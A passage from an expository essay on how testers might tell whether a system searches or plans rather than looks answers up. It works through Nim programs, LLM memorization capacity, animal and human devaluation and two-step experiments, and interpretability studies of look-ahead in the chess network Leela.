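His definition has trouble with yes-or-no questions. He counts a simple logic gate as having two independent outputs, 0 and 1. A program that correctly determines whether any number, however large, is prime also has only these two outputs, so its ratio never grows and by this measure it does not know which numbers are prime.

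A tester's main difficulty is that the definition depends on what happens as n grows without limit, while every test has a longest question. Up to that length, a table and a general method each have a definite ratio. The tester also needs to know C to calculate the ratio.

Choi answers that testing one sufficiently large n is enough in practice. The tester chooses a problem too long for the system to have memorized and checks that each step follows from the last by a short, regular rule. But deciding which problems are too long requires a limit on the system's storage, so the test depends on the same outside information as Shieber's and Harwood's arguments. Checking each step also doesn't guarantee that the system is following the right rule. For example, Papazov and colleagues' faulty adding controller takes every step correctly until the first number has four digits.

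Choi puts a chess engine and the multiplication method in the same class because both have a fixed description and an ever larger range of outputs. The ratio was not meant to distinguish searches from other methods.

### A trillion parameters and ten heaps of Nim

The parameters of a trained neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, limit how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small GPT-type language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. For each string, they compared the number of bits needed to write it down with and without the trained model. The difference is the amount the model has memorized. They repeated this with larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising.

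The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in models that used 16 bits for each parameter, and 3.83 in models that used 32. Doubling the precision therefore added little usable memory. Morris and colleagues estimate the limit at 3.6 overall. The largest model they measured for capacity had 6.86 million parameters.

Other measurements are mostly lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per parameter, based on Morris and colleagues' figure and an earlier estimate from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for small models that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 bits on one model for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model. Longer training might have raised that figure.

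At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could memorize about 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. This extrapolates to a model nearly 150,000 times larger than the largest one in those experiments, and the rate measures what training achieved rather than the most the parameters could hold. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the parameters can hold at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, whatever values they take.

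A full table would not fit in the model for Nim played with ten heaps of up to 1,023 counters each. Each heap has 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sizes, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ positions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. There are 10 × 1,023 = 10,230 possible moves, plus the answer "no move", so each answer takes a little over 13 bits. The full table therefore needs about 1.7 × 10³¹ bits, a million trillion times as many as the model's 16-bit parameters could hold. At the measured capacity, the model could store moves for about 270 billion positions, or one in 5 × 10¹⁸.

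Suppose the model gives the right move in ten positions chosen at random. It has almost certainly not memorized any of them. The best fixed answer for positions missing from the table would be "first heap, one counter", which is right about once in a thousand random positions, so the chance of it being right all ten times is about 1 in 10³⁰. The tester can therefore rule out the full table, provided the model had no outside source to consult. Choi sets the same condition when he counts everything that contributes to the output as part of the system.

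The tester cannot rule out smaller tables that the model uses repeatedly. A table of the exclusive-or of every pair of heap sizes has 1,048,576 entries of ten bits each, about 1.3 megabytes. Nine lookups combine the ten heaps, and ten more find which heap to reduce. A program using these lookups relies on a table at every step and still plays perfectly in all 2¹⁰⁰ positions.

A search that plays out the whole game is also unlikely, but because of its running time rather than its size. The Nim search program is only slightly longer for ten heaps than for three, but at a billion positions a second it would need about 40 trillion years to go through 2¹⁰⁰ positions. To answer in a reasonable time, a search has to skip nearly all of them, for example by judging a position without playing it out.

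Such a search exists, and it is small and fast. It tries each of the at most 10,230 legal moves, computes the exclusive-or of the heaps that would remain, and chooses the first move that makes it zero. The closed-form rule returns the same moves by calculating the right heap size directly. Both the search and the rule fit easily into the model and pass the test.

A heuristic that is usually right might also pass. If it gives a wrong move in one position out of a hundred, it gets ten out of ten random positions right about 90 percent of the time. More random positions would probably expose this heuristic, but not an equally small one whose errors are as rare as the planted exceptions described earlier.

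## The view that success on unfamiliar inputs is the test

Testers who cannot measure a system's size can still test it on inputs it has probably never encountered. The argument is that a table would have no entries for these inputs, so a system that keeps answering correctly must be working the answers out.

### How many questions expose a table

Suppose a table gives the right answer for 99 percent of a domain and a wrong answer everywhere else. If a tester draws n questions independently and at random, the table passes with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37 percent for 100 questions, and it first falls below 1 percent at 459. For a table that covers a share c of the domain, the tester needs

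n > log(0.01) / log(c)

questions to bring the chance of a pass below 1 percent. This comes to 44 questions for a coverage of 90 percent, 4,603 for 99.9 percent and 46,050 for 99.99 percent. A gap one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many questions to find.

If the table guesses correctly with probability g when it has no entry, its chance of answering each question correctly rises from c to c + (1 − c)g. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss gives g = 1/2, and the tester needs 919 questions instead of 459. With Nim's 22 possible answers, blind guessing raises the number only to 481. If the table instead falls back on a heuristic that is right nine times out of ten, it is wrong on only one question in a thousand, and the tester needs 4,603.

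The calculation also assumes that the tester draws questions uniformly from the whole domain. Suppose the gaps make up 1 percent of the domain but only one in 10,000 of the questions testers ask, because testers prefer well-known problems. The table then passes a test of 459 questions about 95.5 percent of the time. A tester who knows roughly where the gaps are needs far fewer questions. If the gaps all lie among the longest 5 percent of inputs, a question from that group hits one a fifth of the time, and 21 questions are enough to hit a gap with about 99 percent probability.

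A table with this coverage would rarely pass, but a pass does not make it 99 percent certain that the system is not a table. If a tester initially thought such a table was a thousand times more likely than a program that is always right, they should still think it about ten times more likely after 459 correct answers. Enough further correct answers will reverse that judgment, but they count only against programs that make mistakes, whether or not they are tables.

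### Nim with larger heaps

Suppose the Nim table contains the 512 positions with heaps of up to 7 counters, and the tester now allows heaps of up to 15. There are now 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 positions, and 3,584 of them are missing from the table. If the table returns "no move" for every missing position, it is wrong each time, and the tester can detect this by asking about any one of them.

The exclusive-or program gets all 3,584 positions right without searching. Even the crude heuristic about two equal heaps gives a winning move in 536 of them, about 15 percent. Success on unfamiliar positions therefore shows that a program has something more general than a list of positions, but this may be a rule rather than search.

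Failure on unfamiliar inputs is just as hard to interpret as success, because a program can fail on them without being a lookup table. For example, a Nim program that takes the exclusive-or of only the last three binary digits of each heap size plays perfectly with heaps of up to 7 counters, but fails on larger ones because it treats a heap of 8 as empty.

A search can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the Nim search has a time limit just long enough for the hardest position with heaps of up to 7, and makes an arbitrary legal move if it runs out of time. It always begins by trying to take one counter from the first heap. Adding a counter to that heap therefore means the program must analyze the old position first, so the new position always takes longer. The hardest position must then have 7 counters in its first heap, and adding an eighth makes the program run out of time. For a single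 heap, each extra counter doubles the number of positions the program examines (counting repeats), from 128 for 7 counters to 32,768 for 15.

This search might get the same scores as a table that has run out of entries. The tester could distinguish them by allowing more time, which would help only the search.

### Changing the goal or the rules

A tester can also keep the questions the same and change what counts as a good answer. Reversing the goal of Nim, as described earlier, makes 72 of the table's entries wrong. The tester could instead change the legal moves, for example by limiting players to three counters per turn. In the position 5, 6, 7, the exclusive-or program would still take four counters from the first heap, which is now illegal. The search program needs only a shorter list of legal moves to calculate that 5, 6, 7 is now a lost position.

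But a stored rule can also allow for this change. With a limit of three, the rule is to divide each heap by four and take the exclusive-or of the remainders. Heaps of 5, 6 and 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 and 3, whose exclusive-or is zero. Bouton's reasoning still applies, because every legal move changes the remainder of one heap, and a player can always lower a remainder to any smaller value. For a limit of k counters, the divisor is k + 1. A program with this extra line takes the limit as an input and plays perfectly under limits that are new to it, without comparing any moves.

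So a changed rule is another unfamiliar input. It is a harder test than larger heaps because fewer stored rules cover it, but a stored rule that is general enough will pass.

### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists test whether animals plan by changing the goals or rules of a task. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, sort the maze experiments that began with Tolman by which of the two changes. In a latent-learning experiment, a rat explores a maze before food appears in one part of it. In a detour experiment, the rat learns the shortest path to the food and then finds that path blocked. An animal that has only stored a value for each action needs further experience to correct those values, while one that compares routes using a world model can choose correctly on its first attempt.

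The standard test of a changed goal is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat returns to the lever, no pellets arrive, so it cannot learn anything new from them. After moderate training, rats press less for devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing, and researchers call the behavior a habit.

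A rat that presses less must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their current value. It could do so without comparing plans if it stored two facts, "the lever gives pellets" and "pellets are bad", and tended to avoid whatever leads to something bad.

A rat or a person who keeps responding may not be acting from habit either. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in people through long training. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to prevent shocks to their left or right wrist. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes and told the students, so anyone who kept pressing the pedal for that wrist seemed to be acting from habit. Longer training did not make this more common in this experiment or in four others. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation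 task* reports another such failure and adds that the original finding in animals does not always replicate. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports no better results from a test that changes the rule so that responding prevents the reward.

Some earlier experimenters had people eat a snack until they were full, found that many still pressed the key for it, and concluded that habits can form in a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 participants, using money instead of food and devaluing one outcome by making it cost money. Apparent habits became much rarer, and those that remained were more common among people for whom the devaluation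 had been less effective. They found the same connection when they reanalyzed data from two of the earlier studies.

Their result matters for any test that changes the goal. If a program carries on as before after a tester announces a new goal, it may be using only stored responses, or it may be searching for plans that serve the old goal.

### A stored map of what comes later

Russek and colleagues examine a way to pass devaluation tests with much less computation than a full search. A system can store a "successor representation", which lists, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state later on. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting from s, with distant visits counting for less, then the value of s is

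V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum covers all states. The map M is a store of past experience. When a reward changes, the system puts the new R into the formula and the values of all earlier states change at once. It never has to trace a path step by step.

The map fails when the paths change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment on people that separates this case from a change in rewards. Suppose participants see pictures 1, 2 and 3 in order and receive ten coins, then pictures 4, 5 and 6 and receive one coin. In the next stage, every sequence starts from the middle, with picture 2 or picture 5. In one condition the rewards swap, so 2 and 3 now lead to one coin, and 5 and 6 lead to ten. In the other, the last pictures swap, so 2 now leads to 6 and one coin, and 5 leads to 3 and ten coins. Participants then choose between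 starting at 1 and starting at 4, neither of which they have seen since the change.

Starting at 4 is now better in both conditions. After the reward swap, a system with a successor map correctly chooses 4, because the map links 4 to 6 and 6 now pays ten coins. After the picture swap, the system wrongly chooses 1, because the map still links 1 to 3 and 3 still pays ten coins. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments by Momennejad and colleagues in which people also had trouble with this second kind of change.

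A detour therefore looks like a better test of planning than devaluation, but whether it works depends on timing. Russek and colleagues propose one version of the system that updates its map at the moment of choice and another that replays stored experiences between choices. If the tester leaves a pause after the pictures swap, replay can correct the stored values before the next choice. The system then makes the same correct choice a planner would, but by retrieving a stored value.

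### The two-step task

A devaluation test makes one change and records one response. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the goal shifts a little on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one screen (call it green) 70 percent of the time, and B leads to another (call it blue) 70 percent of the time. The person then makes a second choice on that screen and either wins money or does not. The chances of winning drift slowly throughout the experiment.

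The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner that knows how the screens are connected becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to the blue screen. An unusual transition should therefore make a planner switch after a win and stay after a loss.

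Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each, and the group showed signs of both strategies. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but their choice also depended on whether the transition had been a usual one, as the planning account predicts. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the planning effect was positive in 10. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two strategies, the median weight was 61 percent on stored values and 39 percent on planning.

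The evidence for planning had to come from the pattern of choices, because winnings alone would not have shown it. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that planning does not improve performance in the task. In similar simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), a program that planned won on 55.7 percent of trials, one that repeated rewarded choices won on 55.8 percent, and random choices won on half.

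### The planner's pattern from a table with four entries

Akam and colleagues showed that this pattern does not require planning either. They simulated a simpler version of the task with bigger differences in reward, as experimenters would want for animals. The usual transitions happen 80 percent of the time, and there is no second choice. One screen gives a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these rates swap every 50 trials.

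They then gave a program a reason to treat the last reward as a signal. It remembers which screen it reached on the previous trial and whether it won, which gives four possible situations, and it learns which first choice works best in each. It ends up with a fixed table of four entries. After choosing A, the three strategies behave as follows:

| What happened after choosing A | Repeating rewarded choices | Planning | The four-entry table |
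|---|---|---|---|
| Green screen (usual), win | Favors A | Favors A | A |
| Blue screen (unusual), win | Favors A | Favors B | B |
| Green screen (usual), loss | Favors B | Favors B | B |
| Blue screen (unusual), loss | Favors B | Favors A | A |

The table matches the planner in every row, and it is good at the task. Within a block of 50 trials, it makes the better first choice 80 percent of the time, whichever screen it has just visited. It therefore reaches the better screen on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of trials and wins on 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 60.8 percent. Errors after each change of block reduce its win rate to about 60.4 percent. In the simulations, the program that repeats rewarded choices won 59.4 percent of trials, and the planner won 64.9 percent.

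An experimenter can still distinguish this table from a planner by checking how earlier trials affect its choices. A planner's choices depend on several earlier trials, whose influence fades gradually, whereas the table uses only the last one. Akam and colleagues therefore built a better imitator. It keeps a running estimate of the probability that green is the better screen, and it chooses A if green is probably better and B otherwise. If the estimate starts at 50 percent, one win on the green screen raises it to 80 percent and a second raises it to about 94 percent. Older trials now affect the imitator's choices just as they affect a planner's, and it wins about as often.

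This program never predicts where A or B will lead, so it has no world model in the sense used here. But a theorem discussed later suggests that an agent with a wide enough range of goals would need one.

The usual analysis can even indicate planning in a program that only repeats rewarded choices. When such a program strongly favors A, it is usually because A is currently the better choice. A good choice more often produces a win after a usual transition or a loss after an unusual one. These two outcomes therefore tend to follow choices that the program already favored and is likely to repeat. The resulting pattern looks like planning, although the program ignores the transitions. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by also accounting for whether each choice had been the better one. Their correction does not expose the four-entry table or its more sophisticated relative.

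With enough data, statistical fitting could distinguish the planner from the better imitator, but the simulations ran for ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, and people usually do about 200 trials. Akam and colleagues doubt that the published human results come from imitation, because the participants learned the structure of the task from instructions and had little time to discover shortcuts. They think the risk is greater for animals, which train for much longer.

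Akam and colleagues also suggest occasionally reversing which screen each choice leads to. This breaks the simple connection between where the last reward came from and which choice is good next. But there are still only four hidden situations, because either screen can be the better one and either choice can be the usual way to reach it. A program could estimate which of the four it was in and again follow a fixed rule, though the estimate would be more complicated. They mention recordings of neural activity as another way to settle the matter.

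### Chess with altered rules

In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished essay, Cunningham describes the theory that a large language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models have more training data than people but generalize less well, so the rarity of a task should predict their failures better than it predicts human ones. In Cunningham's example, a typical language model should be far better at chess than at "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules, while a typical person might be only somewhat better.

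The essay reports no experiment on this. It also uses "lookup table" loosely, counting similar tasks as well as identical ones. Cunningham accepts that a model can succeed at a rare task if it can break the task into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia. These allowances make the theory more plausible but harder to refute. If a model played chmess well, a defender could say that chess was similar enough, or that the model had divided the new game into familiar parts. The theory needs a measure of similarity that researchers can apply before they see the result.

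If models do play chmess much worse, as predicted, that would show that their skill depends on experience with ordinary chess, but not that they don't search. A chess program that searches usually stops long before the end of the game and scores the positions it has reached. If it learned those scores from ordinary chess, they may be wrong for chmess, so the program may play badly even though it searches. Good play wouldn't settle the question either, because a general rule can cover altered games, as it does in Nim.

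### Whether the change had any effect

Before drawing conclusions from an altered game, a tester should work out how well a program would do if it ignored the alteration. In Nim with at most three counters per turn, the old exclusive-or program still gives an acceptable move in 352 of the 512 positions. An acceptable move is a winning move if there is one, and otherwise any legal move, or "no move" when no counters are left. A program can therefore score 69 percent with no understanding of the new rule. The old program's move is illegal in the other 160 positions, so those are the ones worth testing.

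In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) develop this kind of baseline and a related result about how many changes a tester must make. They asked vision-language models, which take images and text, to find the speed of a falling droplet in a video. The speed is the product of three inputs: the distance the droplet moves in the picture, the scale of a ruler in the picture, and the frame rate given in the prompt.

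Suppose a system's answer is proportional to

v₁^θ₁ × v₂^θ₂ × v₃^θ₃,

where the v's are the inputs and each exponent θ measures how strongly the answer depends on one of them. An exponent of zero means the system ignores that input, and a correct system has all three equal to 1. If a tester multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the answer changes by a factor r, then

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃.

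Each test gives one equation for three unknown exponents. In general, a tester needs at least n changes for n inputs, and each must give information that the others combined do not. Making a change larger does not help, because it only multiplies an equation the tester already has.

The droplet shows why. The entries below give the factor by which each system's answer changes:

| System | Ruler's scale doubled | Picture and ruler enlarged twofold | Stated frame rate doubled |
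|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores only the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores only the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tester who changes only the ruler cannot tell a system that ignores the ruler from one that ignores everything. Enlarging the picture distinguishes the two, but the tester still has to test the frame rate separately.

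Khanbayov and colleagues also asked the models to read the ruler. They used equal numbers of videos at the true scale, half that scale and double that scale, so always giving the same answer would be right at most a third of the time. On 27 clips, two Qwen models got 0 of 243 readings right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1 of 240. The models usually reported a round figure, such as 1 millimeter between marks, when the true spacing was 1.5875 millimeters. Each model did better, scoring exactly one third, when told to ignore the video and report the true spacing every time.

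The theorem covers only systems whose answers have the multiplied form above, and the one model that received all three changes did not fit that form, because doubling the ruler's scale and halving it implied exponents of opposite sign. The evidence also comes from a single recording setup. The theorem identifies which inputs a system uses but not how it uses them. The Nim search, the table and the exclusive-or rule each depend on all three heaps, so this method could not distinguish them even if it applied to games.

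### Unfamiliar to whom

Experimenters who train rats know what the animals have learned about levers and pellets, but someone testing a commercial language model often doesn't know what data it was trained on. Without that data, the tester can't directly estimate c in the coverage formula, the share of the test questions that the system has already stored. If all the questions were in the data, c could be 1, and a lookup table would pass however many the tester asked.

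A tester can write new questions and keep them private, but a newly worded question may have the same substance as an old one. Even if the tester can search the training data, a search for exact copies would miss translations, paraphrases and the same problem with different names.

A model could have stored at most a tiny share of the positions in ten-heap Nim, so it is unlikely to have stored one generated at random. But the game itself is not new, and a model that has learned Bouton's rule can apply it to every position.

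The tester might therefore invent a game in which two players take turns moving the rook in Erickson's cube toward the opposite corner, and whoever reaches that corner wins. Even if the training data never mentions this game, perfect play would not show that a model is searching. The rook's moves match those of three-heap Nim, as noted earlier, so a model that maps the game to Nim can use the exclusive-or rule.

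## The view that the answer lies in the internal structure

Another reply to the table argument is that testers should look inside a system, rather than try to infer its method from its size or its responses to unfamiliar questions and changed goals. On this view, whether a system searches depends on the algorithm it runs, and its behavior is at best a clue. Hubinger and colleagues take this view when they define an optimizer by its internal structure.

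Hubinger and colleagues do not define an optimizer by its results, because for any system, even a brick, an observer can write down an objective that its behavior achieves perfectly. For example, the objective could give a score of 1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. They therefore distinguish the objective an observer could infer from behavior, which every system has, from the objective a system actually uses to rank its options, which only an optimizer has.

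They mention TreeQN, a neural network with a built-in tree search, and suggest that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network without that design. They also concede that nobody knows whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. A tester who finds search inside a system therefore knows how it chooses, but not whether it has a stable aim.

### What to look for

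Suppose a tester can pause the three Nim programs in the middle of a move, read their memory and change it. The heaps hold 5, 6 and 7 counters, and all three programs are about to take four from the first.

| Program | What its memory holds | What the tester changes | The new move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The position 1, 6, 7 and the verdict that the opponent loses from there | Reverses the verdict | Second heap, four counters |
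| Table | Row number 375 | Changes it to 374, the row for 5, 6, 6 | First heap, five counters |
| Exclusive-or rule | The number 4, and then 1, the new size of the first heap | Changes the 4 to a 1 | First heap, one counter |

The search program's memory contains a position that the game has not yet reached. But the exclusive-or program also holds some information about the future, because it calculates the new size of the heap before it moves. A tester who looked only for signs of the next position would find them in both programs.

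The rule picks a move without evaluating any others for comparison. The search, by contrast, has already tried taking one, two and three counters from the first heap and rejected each because the opponent would win.

Changing the contents of a program's memory shows whether the program uses them. For example, a programmer could add a search to the lookup table that works out future positions but has no influence on which move the program chooses. Reversing an evaluation in that search would not change the move.

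All three changes in the table above affect the move, so an effect alone is not evidence of search. The tester must also check whether the new move is the one a comparison would produce. When the tester changes the search program's evaluation of its first winning move, the program chooses the next winning move in its order, taking four counters from the second heap. The changes to the other two programs produce losing moves. Good internal evidence of search would therefore show that a system represents future states, that it uses these representations to compare candidate moves, and that interfering with the representations changes its choice in the way expected from the comparison.

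This is easy to check in a program that a person wrote, but nobody wrote the algorithm that a trained neural network runs. Researchers have to reconstruct it from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define in *Unboxing the Black Box* as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. They distinguish methods that only observe the network from methods that alter it to test what its parts do.

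### Leela's future moves

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has provided some of the most detailed evidence of this kind. It normally combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with an ordinary search program, which explores them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes one position, passes it once through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

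Jenner and colleagues tested the chess network Leela on puzzles in which only one first move wins. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. They wanted to know whether Leela already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move. They started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500.

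Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change one square's activations at a time. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added or removed. They picked alterations that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this lowered the probability Leela gave the right move, those activations must have held information needed to choose it.

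In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88. The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, so a drop of 1.88 takes a probability of 50 percent down to 13 percent. Leaving out the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, copying the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

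The second piece of evidence comes from attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to the landing square of the first, where the network needs it to score the first move. The head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. Deleting only the connection between those two landing squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Deleting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

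Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose connections follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece could do from a square before the piece gets there.

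The third line of evidence comes from a probe, a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the landing square of the third move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random parameters, so the probe could not have been solving the puzzles by itself.

These results are much harder to explain with a table of positions than with some form of look-ahead. But they cover only a selection of difficult puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83 percent of the puzzles, up from 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed, so part of what they found may be a mechanism for handling sacrifices.

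They also traced only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they say one might call search. Their experiments show that Leela represents future moves and uses them. The exclusive-or program for Nim also represents and uses part of a future position, though it needs much less calculation to find it.

### Two lines of play at once

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for evidence that Leela compares alternative continuations. He collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good continuations, A and B, whose first moves Leela gave about equal probability. He then copied in activations from an altered board, as Jenner and colleagues had done. Doing this at the landing square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and doing it at the landing square of A's third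 move often made B's first move more likely.

A network that judged each first move by what follows it would behave this way. But the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100 percent, so anything that weakens B will tend to strengthen A. Leela might have one stored pattern that favors A and another that favors B, with each pattern including the square of a later move. Damaging the second pattern would shift the choice to A even if the network never evaluated the positions at the end of the two lines. Cruz accepts that he cannot definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

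Other parts of his study give some support to each interpretation. A probe could still find traces of the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The head in layer 12 also seemed to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it occurred at the start of a line or two turns later. This suggests that the network reuses a general procedure, since a store of separate tricks would probably treat the two cases differently.

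On the other hand, the procedure is quite specialized. The head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands on a different square. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, copying activations into any single head had little effect. Cruz also found that the head matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in positions that do not. The Nim search, by contrast, applies the same procedure to every position.

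### Solutions that never reach the board

Leela either solved each of these puzzles or found one of two good moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's final output stage to the activations of an earlier layer to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there.

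In many cases an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. The 2026 version of the study by Sandmann and colleagues examines 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". They selected the puzzles by the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela's final answer had to be wrong. They also required that, once given the correct first move, Leela would give each of its own later moves in the winning line a probability above 50 percent.

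A natural guess is that look-ahead fails in these positions. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of the earlier tests:

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Copying activations from an altered board | The landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect |
| Deleting one connection in the layer 12 head | Log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles |
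| Reading the third move with a probe | Up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles |

Interference had somewhat smaller effects than on solved puzzles, partly because Leela gives the right move a lower probability to begin with. But the network still represented the later moves of the winning line and used them.

Something after the look-ahead must therefore change the choice. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last step that passes information between squares, so the final processing step removed it. The lost solutions were mostly aggressive, and about 87 percent involved a sacrifice. Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68 percent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would affect features of the position such as king safety. These moves favored attack in the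 early and middle layers, then shifted increasingly toward safety in the late layers.

They then tried to reverse this preference by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations in layer 13, which reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the strength of the change using a different set of puzzles.

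This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the final choice, but it does not prove that the recovered solutions came from look-ahead. The winning move in a chess puzzle is often a sacrifice, so making any player more aggressive would help. With the same change, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so those solutions could not have been recovered from an earlier layer.

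A separate test provides a more direct link to look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles in which copying activations had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end. When they deleted the single connection in layer 12, the right move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, so its rank there depended on that connection. In the rest, other heads or simpler heuristics may have supported the move.

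Leela's wrong answers in these puzzles look like those of a program that never considers what comes next. One extra line at the end of the Nim search program could produce a similar fault. Whenever the chosen move would empty a heap, the line makes the program take one counter from that heap instead. In the position 0, 0, 2, the search finds that taking both counters wins, but the extra line makes the program take only one, and the opponent wins by taking the other. A tester who saw only this move might think that the program could not look even one turn ahead, although it had just examined every continuation.

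A tester who asked only for moves would not see the lost knowledge, but it does show up in another part of Leela, which estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this part rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela but ran the interventions on only one network. They also do not know exactly how the last layers override the solution.

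### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Looking inside a system would settle whether it searches only if the internal evidence supported a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to list a great many possible explanations. One network computed the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and output.

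Méloux and colleagues followed the two strategies that researchers commonly use. In the first, the researcher looks for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and then works out what each neuron in it does. They found 85 different circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate such as AND or OR to each neuron in a circuit and checked whether the neuron's activations were consistent with it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

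In the second strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Exclusive-or has many possible algorithms, including these:

```
(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)
```

To test the first formula, a researcher has to find neurons that seem to hold the value of "A AND B". If the inputs are 1 and 0, that value is 0 and the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, the value is 1. The researcher runs the network on 1 and 0 but replaces those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 1 and 1. According to the formula, the output should change to 0. If the network's output matches the formula's after every such replacement, the formula passes the test.

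Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both. Even after removing redundant matches, they had 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network. An experimenter who had thought of only one algorithm would have found it and might have stopped there.

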